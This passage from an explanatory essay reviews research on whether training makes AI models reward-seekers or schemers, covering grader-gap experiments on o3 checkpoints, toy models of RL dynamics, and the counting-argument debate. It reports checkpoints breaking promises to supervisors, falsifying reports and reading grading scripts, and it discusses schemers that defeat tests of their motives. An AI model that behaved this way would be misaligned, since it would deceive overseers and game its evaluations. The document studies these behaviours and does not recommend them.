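3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set. Each copy trains on roughly 9,200 documents, or about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), split evenly between the two parties.
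4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

If R is the share of solutions with comprehensions, the grader gap is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers. They leave out how AI models behave, because the model might otherwise imitate behaviour it had read about.

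A second party with conflicting preferences is necessary because a model that wants to please its users might otherwise take the grader's preferences as evidence of what the users want. Early experiments with one party at a time had this problem. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

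The researchers repeated the test with single or double quotation marks and with two error-handling styles. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. The law served as a control because there is little reason for it to affect the code that models write.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It also detected a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack its rewards. The grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the reward hacker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the gap grew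 far less in a second reward hacker, based on the model Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

### Early and late checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to OpenAI's o3 model. They used checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the checkpoints often sided with the grader over users or leadership, and the average gap between the grader and these parties grew from early to late in training. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

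A conflict over quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested one over honesty. In the Broken Promises Coding evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then turns out to need that tool to complete the task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

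| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. Each percentage comes from about 300 samples, so chance can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. A second honesty evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In its reasoning, the late checkpoint often acknowledged the conflict and explicitly chose to follow the grader.

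Both sets of documents had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking in the early checkpoint well below its original level. The late checkpoint, however, stayed near its original level when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. Comparing the two copies removes a side effect only if it is the same in both.

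Another possibility is that late checkpoints are better at acting on what they have read. The other gaps changed little, which is some evidence against this, but not conclusive. A model that was indifferent between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had absorbed the documents. The model also recalled the planted beliefs poorly in some environments, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

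Even so, the experiment is good evidence that this model became more sensitive to its grader during training. It is much weaker evidence about how often training has that effect, because all the o3 checkpoints come from one lineage and so count as a single observation. In the first outside attempt at a comparison, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the finding about o3, because the two models differ in many ways, but it makes generalising from that finding risky.

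The training data were also not necessarily ambiguous. Real graders make mistakes, and whenever one rewards something the designers did not want, reward-seeking predicts the reward better than the intended goal does. Højmark and colleagues report that some checkpoints from the run searched for the grading script and read it, which would help only if the grader had weaknesses to exploit. Part of the trend may therefore have arisen because reward-seeking fit the training data better, rather than from a preference between goals that fit equally well.

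### One strategy against many habits

A model trained with reinforcement learning could earn full reward by learning a separate habit for each kind of task, without ever thinking about reward. *Physics of RL*, a post on toy models of training, examines when training would favour one general strategy, such as reward-seeking, over these separate habits.

In each environment, the model reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise relies on a local habit. Its expected reward is

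p × s + (1 − p) × h,

where s is the average reward when it reasons about reward and h is the average when it doesn't. Training raises p when s is larger than h. It also improves both s and h, each in proportion to how often the model uses that approach, and either can eventually reach a perfect score.

With a single environment, reward-seeking prevails if it starts out more effective and the habit doesn't catch up too fast, or if it improves quickly enough to overtake the habit. More environments favor reward-seeking when what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the others and the habits don't. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail. This relation is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

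A small example shows where such a line can come from. Suppose that in each of N environments the model fails 89% of the time, succeeds by a local habit 10% of the time and succeeds by reward-seeking 1% of the time. Either kind of success earns a reward of 1. The network stores a score for each strategy, and a strategy's weight w, the exponential of its score, is proportional to the probability of using it. A standard training update changes each score in proportion to the strategy's probability times its advantage over the average reward. Each habit has its own score and learns only from its own environment. Reward-seeking has one score that every environment updates, so

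(growth rate of w_seek) / (growth rate of w_habit) = N × w_seek / w_habit.

Solving this equation shows that 1/w_seek − N/w_habit stays constant during training. If w_seek starts at 0.01 and w_habit at 0.10, the constant is 100 − 10N.

| Environments | Most that reward-seeking's weight can grow | Most that a habit's weight can grow | Result of long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 times | No limit | Habits |
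| 5 | 2 times | No limit | Habits |
| 10 | No limit | No limit | Both, still at 1 to 10 |
| 20 | No limit | 2 times | Reward-seeking |
| 100 | No limit | 1.11 times | Reward-seeking |

Reward-seeking wins when the number of environments exceeds the ratio of the two strategies' starting probabilities, which is 10 here. If reward-seeking started at 0.1%, it would need more than 100 environments to win. Dividing a fixed amount of training among more environments does not change this threshold, because it slows the learning of both strategies equally.

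The description-length account also favours one general strategy over many habits, but the switch happens at a different number of environments than in the toy model. Under the textbook prior, a 10-bit general strategy has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and each 2-bit habit has a probability of 1 in 4. A full set of habits for N environments takes 2N bits, so the general strategy is shorter once there are more than five environments. In the toy model, the general strategy is favoured only when there are more than 256. Because both accounts predict that variety favours generality, observing that trend wouldn't show that training minimises description length, but observing where the switch happens might.

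*Physics of RL* simulates environments that differ from one another and gets similar results, provided that reward-seeking has an average advantage and carries over at least as well as the habits do. It warns against taking the details too seriously because, for example, real behaviour does not divide neatly into reward-seeking and habit, and skill at one probably helps with the other. A reader commenting on the post objects that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, since working out what a grader rewards is useless to a model that can't do the task. The extra reasoning would then be a disadvantage with no benefit. The post also considers a version in which local skill makes reward-seeking more effective, and predicts that reward-seeking would emerge more easily there.

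Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a model trait more common. The researchers checked the framework against several training setups and models. They argue that such measurements provide a shared basis for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the debate.

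Reward-seeking isn't the only general strategy, however. Doing what the user wants also applies in every environment, and so does scheming for some long-term end. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seekers have no special status even among motivations that track what training reinforces. A model might aim at reward for the whole episode or at the return on each individual action, and the two can differ. The argument from variety explains why general strategies beat narrow habits, but it gives no reason to expect one general strategy rather than another.

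### When the starting point decides

If two general strategies share the same environments and earn the same reward, N drops out of the example above. The quantity 1/w₁ − 1/w₂ then stays constant, and the strategy that started out more common ends up with nearly all of the probability. This happens because training reinforces a strategy only when the model uses it, so a small early lead grows. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied this effect in a post on toy models and calls it "rich-get-richer".

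Geodesic's model includes different motives that can produce the same actions. An "aligned" and a "misaligned" way of thinking complete the training task equally often, but outside training the aligned one usually succeeds and the misaligned one usually fails. Three simulated runs that began with different mixtures of the two were indistinguishable throughout training, but only the run that began with more aligned thinking generalised well. For such a pair, the prior over goals depends almost entirely on the model before reinforcement learning.

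Chance also affects the result, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic started two equally rewarded actions at exactly the same probability, different runs ended with different mixtures of them, depending on which action the model happened to try first. The runs varied less when each update used more attempts and took a smaller step. An average choice rate of one half in such an experiment could therefore come from runs that each settled firmly on one action.

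A model that initially favours one behaviour is less likely to keep it if another earns more reward. In another simulation, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time, while cheating always earns full reward. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to do the task honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Similarly, enough counterexamples eventually outweigh a shortcut's simplicity.

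Geodesic says these illustrations don't prove anything about language models. The group does cite an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned language models to have a chosen mixture of behaviours and then observed similar dynamics under reinforcement learning. Those starting mixtures were artificial, and the toy models rely on an assumption about how common reward-seeking is after ordinary pretraining, compared with a wish to do what the user asked.

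### Which of these studies control complexity?

The studies differ a good deal in how well they establish that one of the competing solutions is simpler.

| Study | What competes | Control of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues | Grammatical and surface features | None in bits, but separate runs tested whether models could learn each feature |
| Deora and colleagues, chains and regression | A small family of rules and a larger family that contains it | Set in advance by the number of free parameters |
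| Deora and colleagues, GPT-4 | Copying one bit and taking a majority of three | One rule is plainly simpler, but by an unmeasured amount |
| Soligo, Turner and colleagues | General and narrow harmfulness | Efficiency measured on the finished solutions |
| Højmark and colleagues | The grader and other parties | None |
| Toy models | General strategies and local habits, or two equally rewarded strategies | None; starting probability takes its place |

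The experiments that control complexity most tightly use competing solutions that least resemble goals. Deora and colleagues know exactly how many parameters separate their explanations, but their transformers choose an explanation for a single prompt and don't acquire an aim from training. Soligo, Turner and colleagues study a disposition that training creates, but they measured its efficiency after they knew which solution models learn, and they did not build a series of solution pairs with larger and smaller gaps.

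Højmark and colleagues matched their documents closely for length and variety, which controls the measurement but not the complexity of the goals. "Do what the grader rewards" and "do what the user wants" are about equally short in English, and a capable model has concepts of both graders and users, so simplicity may have had little to do with the outcome. If o3 learned reward-seeking mainly because it was simple, one might also expect it to appear early in training, as the simple first policies of Elliott and colleagues' gridworld agents did. Instead, it grew towards the end. That late growth would be expected if reward-seeking were a rare general strategy reinforced in many environments, or if the model gradually discovered its grader's mistakes.

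*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could distinguish between some of these explanations. A researcher would choose a language model and a set of environments in which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, then fine-tune the model to set how often it reasons that way at the start. Training on single environments, and then on larger and larger subsets, would show whether variety lowers the starting probability that reward-seeking needs to become the dominant strategy. To extend the design to complexity, the researcher would also have to measure each strategy's code length for the same pretrained model before training on the environments.

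## What would a clear result show about frontier systems, and what would it leave open?

The graded maze experiment described earlier is designed so that a clear result would bear only on the claim that training favours simple solutions among those that earn the same reward.

### Four possible results

If nearly every network learned the simpler goal, even at a gap of a few bits, that claim would gain strong support, at least for small agents. The argument would then depend on whether the intended goal is more complex than its rivals, which it need not be. Carlsmith points out that designers might intend something as simple as getting gold coins within an episode (one attempt at a task), and a strong bias towards simpler goals would then help them. He also suggests learning to create misaligned models that don't scheme, perhaps by training a model towards a very simple goal, because he is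 much more worried about schemers.

If the simpler goal won only slightly more often, a weak form of the claim would still hold, and the size of the gap in complexity between the goals would matter a great deal. Carlsmith's rough limit on that gap is 50 bits for a model that already has the relevant concepts. The table applies the earlier formula for the choice rate to a 50-bit gap and to a smaller one.

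| Strength of bias (b) | Choice rate of the simpler goal, 5-bit gap | Choice rate of the simpler goal, 50-bit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 97% |
| 0.02 | 52% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 59% |

A bias that is hard to detect in a maze could therefore still determine which goal a frontier model learns, if the possible goals differ by the full 50 bits. Carlsmith doubts the difference is that large. He grants that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but thinks the differences "may be quite small", especially once a model understands the world well.

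A weak bias toward simple goals would not be reassuring in itself, because complex goals far outnumber simple ones. If the number of possible goals doubles with each extra bit and b is 0.1, goals of 30 bits are together about 260,000 times as likely as goals of 10 bits. The concern would then be the number of unintended goals rather than their simplicity.

Which goal the network learns might instead depend on some other property, such as how easily the network detects each target. The claim about simplicity would then lose support. Its defenders could restate it in terms of the new property, but they would have to show that unintended goals have more of that property, which could be difficult. For example, if networks tend to learn the goal that is most salient during training, the intended goal may have an advantage, because developers often describe it to the model at length. *The behavioral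 selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists this among the reasons to expect intended motivations.

Finally, the random seed might determine which goal a network learns. Each network would firmly pursue one goal, but the choice rate would stay near one half at every complexity gap. This would be evidence against a simplicity bias over the range tested, but unintended goals could still be likely. If ten goals earn full reward, only one of them is intended, and each is equally likely to be learned, a developer who trains one large model has a nine in ten chance of getting an unintended goal.

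Even if training runs split evenly between the goals, it may still be possible to influence which goal a model learns. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), small differences at the start of reinforcement learning grow into large ones. The group's research focuses on the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", its term for the alignment-relevant properties a model has acquired before heavy reinforcement learning begins. If early tendencies decide which goal a model learns, developers could try to set those tendencies.

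### Maximizing hydrogen

Carlsmith gives an example of what a very strong simplicity bias would predict. Suppose that "maximize hydrogen" happens to be the simplest possible long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of the world. Suppose also that training selects very hard for simple goals, that this selection favours schemers, and that the path training takes doesn't matter. A model trained entirely on collecting gold coins would then be likely to end up scheming to maximize hydrogen, although hydrogen never came up in training.

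Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. Most stories about schemers involve a goal with some connection to training, such as getting gold over all time. Human goals are also related to reproductive fitness in ways we can understand, though he adds that evolution may be unusually path dependent.

The prediction depends heavily on the strength of the bias. Suppose the hydrogen goal takes 10 bits and the gold goal takes 20, and gold's prominence in training multiplies its odds by 8. With b = 1, hydrogen is still 128 times as likely as gold, but with b = 0.1, gold is four times as likely as hydrogen. Anyone who finds the hydrogen outcome absurd should therefore doubt either that the bias is strong or that complexity is the main influence on a model's goals.

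One could avoid the absurd outcome by saying that prominence in training makes a goal simpler for the model to pursue. Carlsmith replies that the intended goal and the reward itself would then get the same advantage, since both are especially prominent in training.

Carlsmith also sees a conflict between a very strong simplicity bias and the usual motive for scheming. If training will turn a schemer's goal into something simpler anyway, the schemer can't protect that goal by performing well. Hubinger's answer, as Carlsmith reports it, is that the model would reason about what kind of model it should be. There is some chance that training's biases favour it, so it should make sure that it also performs well. Carlsmith objects that a model has no reason to think the biases favour it if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

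### Counting arguments

According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to earn high reward for other reasons. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

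Their main objection is that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems. Someone who considered every function equally likely would therefore have expected the network to fail on new problems.

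Networks can fit their training data and still fail to generalize. Belrose and Pope describe work in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalized well, yet ordinary training avoids such networks.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line drawn from edge to edge of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/3 if the line's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if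 its distance from the centre along a radius is, and 1/4 if its midpoint is. The share of goals that are unintended similarly depends on how one lists the goals.

Hubinger replies that Belrose and Pope should count programs, or settings of the weights, rather than functions. A simple function leaves more of the network free to vary, so more settings produce it. Other participants discuss this reply below the essay.

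To illustrate with the addition example, suppose a network's weights hold 20,000 bits, a procedure for addition takes 500 bits, and a list of the 992 training answers takes about 14,000.

- Addition leaves 19,500 bits free, so 2¹⁹⁵⁰⁰ settings implement it.
- Memorising leaves 6,000 bits free, so 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings do it, whatever they answer on new problems.

Addition is by far the most likely result, although a vast number of other functions also fit the data. Real weights don't divide neatly into used and unused bits, but the experiments with random weights found a similar tendency. On this view, that networks generalize is evidence for Hubinger's way of reasoning, because it suggests that training has the kind of bias his argument needs.

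A participant in the same discussion asks why the number of goals still matters if simplicity determines the weights. Another answers that one multiplies the number of goals by their relative probability, and that under any reasonable weighting most of the total falls on unintended goals. That last claim is the weak point, because generalization shows that training favours addition over a list 28 times as long, but not how likely training is to produce a 20-bit goal rather than a 25-bit one. A choice-rate experiment would measure that likelihood.

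Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their parody, a simplicity bias should favour a network that memorises its training data, because the network could give the same answer to everything else, and a constant answer is very simple. But such a network would still have to store the training answers, which makes it far more complex than one that adds. A schemer doesn't have to store the answers, because it can work out each one as needed. The parody therefore doesn't refute the argument about schemers, though a schemer may need extra machinery for reasoning about its situation.

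They also cite known biases of real networks as evidence. For example, they argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. This argument is weaker for models that reason in writing. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 explicitly reasoned about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

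Belrose and Pope also point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Networks can learn sharp changes when training rewards them. For example, adding "not" to an instruction can reverse what a good assistant does. But training never rewards a schemer's final change of behaviour, so the objection remains partly valid.

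The two sides agree that networks have strong inductive biases but disagree about what they are. As Sterkenburg argues, every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, so the practical task is to find out which ones a given method makes. Belrose has said that it would be a shock if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. It would count against that view if the choice rate rose steadily with the difference in program length after researchers controlled for sensitivity and ease of detection. A rate that followed sensitivity instead would support it.

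### Do small networks have goals?

Belrose and Pope distinguish two views of goals. Under goal realism, a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that explains what the system does. They prefer goal reductionism, under which talk of goals is a way of summarising patterns of behaviour.

Belrose and Pope illustrate the difference with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about frogs. In a frog's natural environment, small black dots in the air are usually flies. Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots, because both catch the same number of flies. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet, and that there is no precise inner aim for selection to get right.

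Experiments on ambiguous training data are compatible with either view. A biologist could release black pellets to see whether the frog snaps at them, just as a researcher could test a network in a maze with the cheese and dish apart. Belrose says the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. One open question the essay lists is which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations. A choice rate partly answers that question, whatever one thinks a goal is.

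Applying the result to frontier systems is harder to defend if the argument depends on a separate goal component, as in Hubinger's three-part picture. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a component because it would be inefficient. Machinery that could pursue any goal has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal, and it can't take full advantage of the regularities of one task.

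Belrose and Pope add that an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to its behaviour. For example, a hospital planning system might have a language model propose many plans for an operation and a classifier pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, it would probably find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not start plotting to prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope concede that real internal search would be less crude, but expect it to have similar problems.

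The tile maze largely avoids this difficulty because its two goals differ only in the target, but this also makes it less representative of frontier systems. In a frontier system, the goal and the skills that serve it may develop together, and the simplicity bias would then apply to the combination. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise notes that discussions of simplicity usually concern the goal alone, rather than all the weights involved in pursuing it. A strong preference for simple targets in a maze would therefore reveal little about which combination of goal and skills a frontier system would learn.

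### Prior knowledge

In a maze, one goal is more complex than another largely because its target is more complex to detect. A pretrained model already has the concepts, so the relevant complexity is how much it takes to turn a concept into a goal. Nobody has a reliable intuition about how many parameters it takes to turn the concept of honesty, for example, into a motive. Carlsmith suspects that the differences between goals here are "very small indeed", but he considers this even more uncertain than the complexity of the concepts.

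Pretraining also determines which behaviours a model tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models don't learn certain reward hacks during reinforcement learning because they never try them, even though the hacks would have been reinforced. In a maze, by contrast, even an agent that moves at random soon reaches every kind of tile. The same paper predicts that pretraining will have less influence as developers put more optimisation pressure on behaviour, so an experiment on pretrained models should vary the amount of reinforcement learning as well as the complexity gap.

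A frontier model may also think about its own motives and decide that one of its goals is a mistake, which an agent that can only choose between four moves can't do. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) says that the original account left out an important factor, the effect of reflection and deliberation on an AI system's motivations. Even if training instilled goals in both kinds of system in the same way, the frontier model's goals might change afterwards.

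### Goals that reward deliberate good performance

CoinRun came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay because it seems to offer grounds for optimism. Moving the coin in only about 2% of levels made agents much more likely to fetch it. One participant pointed out that this wasn't obvious in advance, since astronomically many strange goals fit the extra levels just as well. A bias towards simplicity would explain why agents didn't learn one of those goals.

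Another participant replies that this doesn't apply to a deceptively aligned model, which would give the right answers on the extra examples too. CoinRun agents are far from capable of such deception.

An agent that wanted hydrogen would get no reward in a maze, because it couldn't work out that reaching the right tile might help it get hydrogen later. Experiments that compare two simple goals therefore leave out most of the goals covered by the argument about schemers, which limits what they can show.

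A pairwise choice rate can also mislead when there are many rivals. Suppose b = 1, the intended goal takes 20 bits, and 1,000 long-term goals each take 25 bits. Against any one of them, the network learns the intended goal about 97% of the time. But together the long-term goals are about 31 times as likely as the intended one. If the reasoning needed for scheming adds 5 bits to each, the long-term goals together are only about as likely as the intended one. To predict what training will produce, one would need to know b, the number of rival goals, and how many bits that reasoning adds.

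Carlsmith proposes studying the components of scheming separately, since a real schemer would try to defeat any test of its motives. He lists three: awareness of being a model in training, goals that extend beyond the current episode, and seeking reward as a way of gaining power. In one proposed experiment, researchers would train models that lack this awareness on episodes of different lengths, then test how far into the future the models' goals extend.

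This could easily become an experiment on complexity, because "get coins" and "get coins before the episode ends" fit the same training data if nothing the model does can affect later episodes. The goal without a time limit is shorter to state, and it is also the one that could motivate scheming. Carlsmith suggests using more capable models than earlier studies did, because the model may need enough sense of time to weigh some coins now against more coins later.

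He also asks whether models in studies of goal misgeneralization tend to adopt simpler stand-in goals, provided that researchers have some independent way to judge simplicity. Although his own report is mostly theoretical, he expects experiments to be the most informative way to study scheming and the most likely to produce agreement.

### How far should a toy result change one's mind?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on transfer. Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that frontier training strongly favours simple goals, and let t be the probability that the bias found in toy networks carries over. If it doesn't carry over, assume that the toy result is uninformative. After a decisive result in favour of simplicity, the new probability is

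t + (1 − t) × p.

With p = 50% and t = 30%, the probability rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. A decisive result against a simplicity bias would instead lower it from 50% to 35%.

| Chance that the toy bias carries over | After a decisive result for simplicity | After a decisive result against it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 45% |
| 30% | 65% | 35% |
| 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

The 30% is an illustration, not an estimate from data. The calculation assumes that the toy result doesn't change the chance of transfer. On these assumptions, training thousands more small networks of the same kind can't raise the figure above 65%, because the remaining doubt is about frontier systems.

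The 65% applies only to the claim about training's bias. The conclusion that training produces unintended goals also requires those goals to be simpler. If that second claim is independent of the first and has a 50% probability, the probability that both are true rises from 25% to about 33%.

### What would make transfer more likely?

The most useful evidence would be a slope, b, that stays the same as networks grow. If b is 0.2 in networks with 10,000, 100,000 and a million parameters, one might guess that it would also be 0.2 at a trillion, where a 50-bit gap would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the simpler goal. If b instead falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 across those three sizes, and keeps halving with every tenfold increase, it would be about 0.003 at a trillion parameters. With the same gap, networks would then learn the simpler goal only 53% of the time. Both extrapolations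 cover six orders of magnitude, so intermediate sizes would be worth testing too.

Two proposed mechanisms differ in how this slope should change with network size. The explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling is that simple goals free up parameters for other uses. If so, saving 50 parameters should matter less as networks grow. If training instead favours simple goals because more settings of the weights produce them, each bit saved doubles the number of settings in a network of any size, and b should stay roughly constant. Measuring the slope in networks of several sizes would therefore help identify the mechanism, and knowing the mechanism would make extrapolation safer.

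A proposed mechanism can also be circular. Carlsmith worries about this with the Levin bound, a theoretical result often cited on this topic. In one summary he has seen, a function counts as simple *because* random weights often produce it. He finds the measurements with Lempel-Ziv complexity more substantive.

The idealised Bayesian learner described earlier can prefer a simpler policy to one that earns more reward. *Patterning* (2026) speculates that such a learner may favour acquiring resources, because this pattern is common to many environments and so simpler to represent than the best policy for each. If so, experiments in which both goals earn exactly the same reward would miss some of the cases in which simplicity matters.

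The slope would also need to hold across architectures. The differences between transformers and LSTMs described earlier, which *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) also cites, are a reason to doubt that it would. If b varied greatly between architectures in the maze experiment, only results from networks built like frontier models would be very informative about those models. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with pretrained networks and measure each goal's complexity for the same network.

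*Physics of RL* recommends that researchers follow the language-model experiments described earlier by measuring the same quantities in frontier training runs and checking whether the predictions of its theory of reward-seeking hold. According to the post, starting with existing frontier runs would be hopeless because nobody could study each assumption separately.

Publishing predictions before training would make such checks more convincing, since explanations fitted afterwards, like the one for CoinRun, are easy to find. Suppose a researcher uses the maze results to predict which of two goals a pretrained model will learn, and the prediction has a 90% chance of being right if the toy bias transfers and a 50% chance otherwise. One correct prediction would raise the probability of transfer from 30% to about 44%, and three independent ones would raise it to 71%. After three, the decisive maze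 result would support an 86% probability that frontier training favours simple goals, compared with 65% without them.
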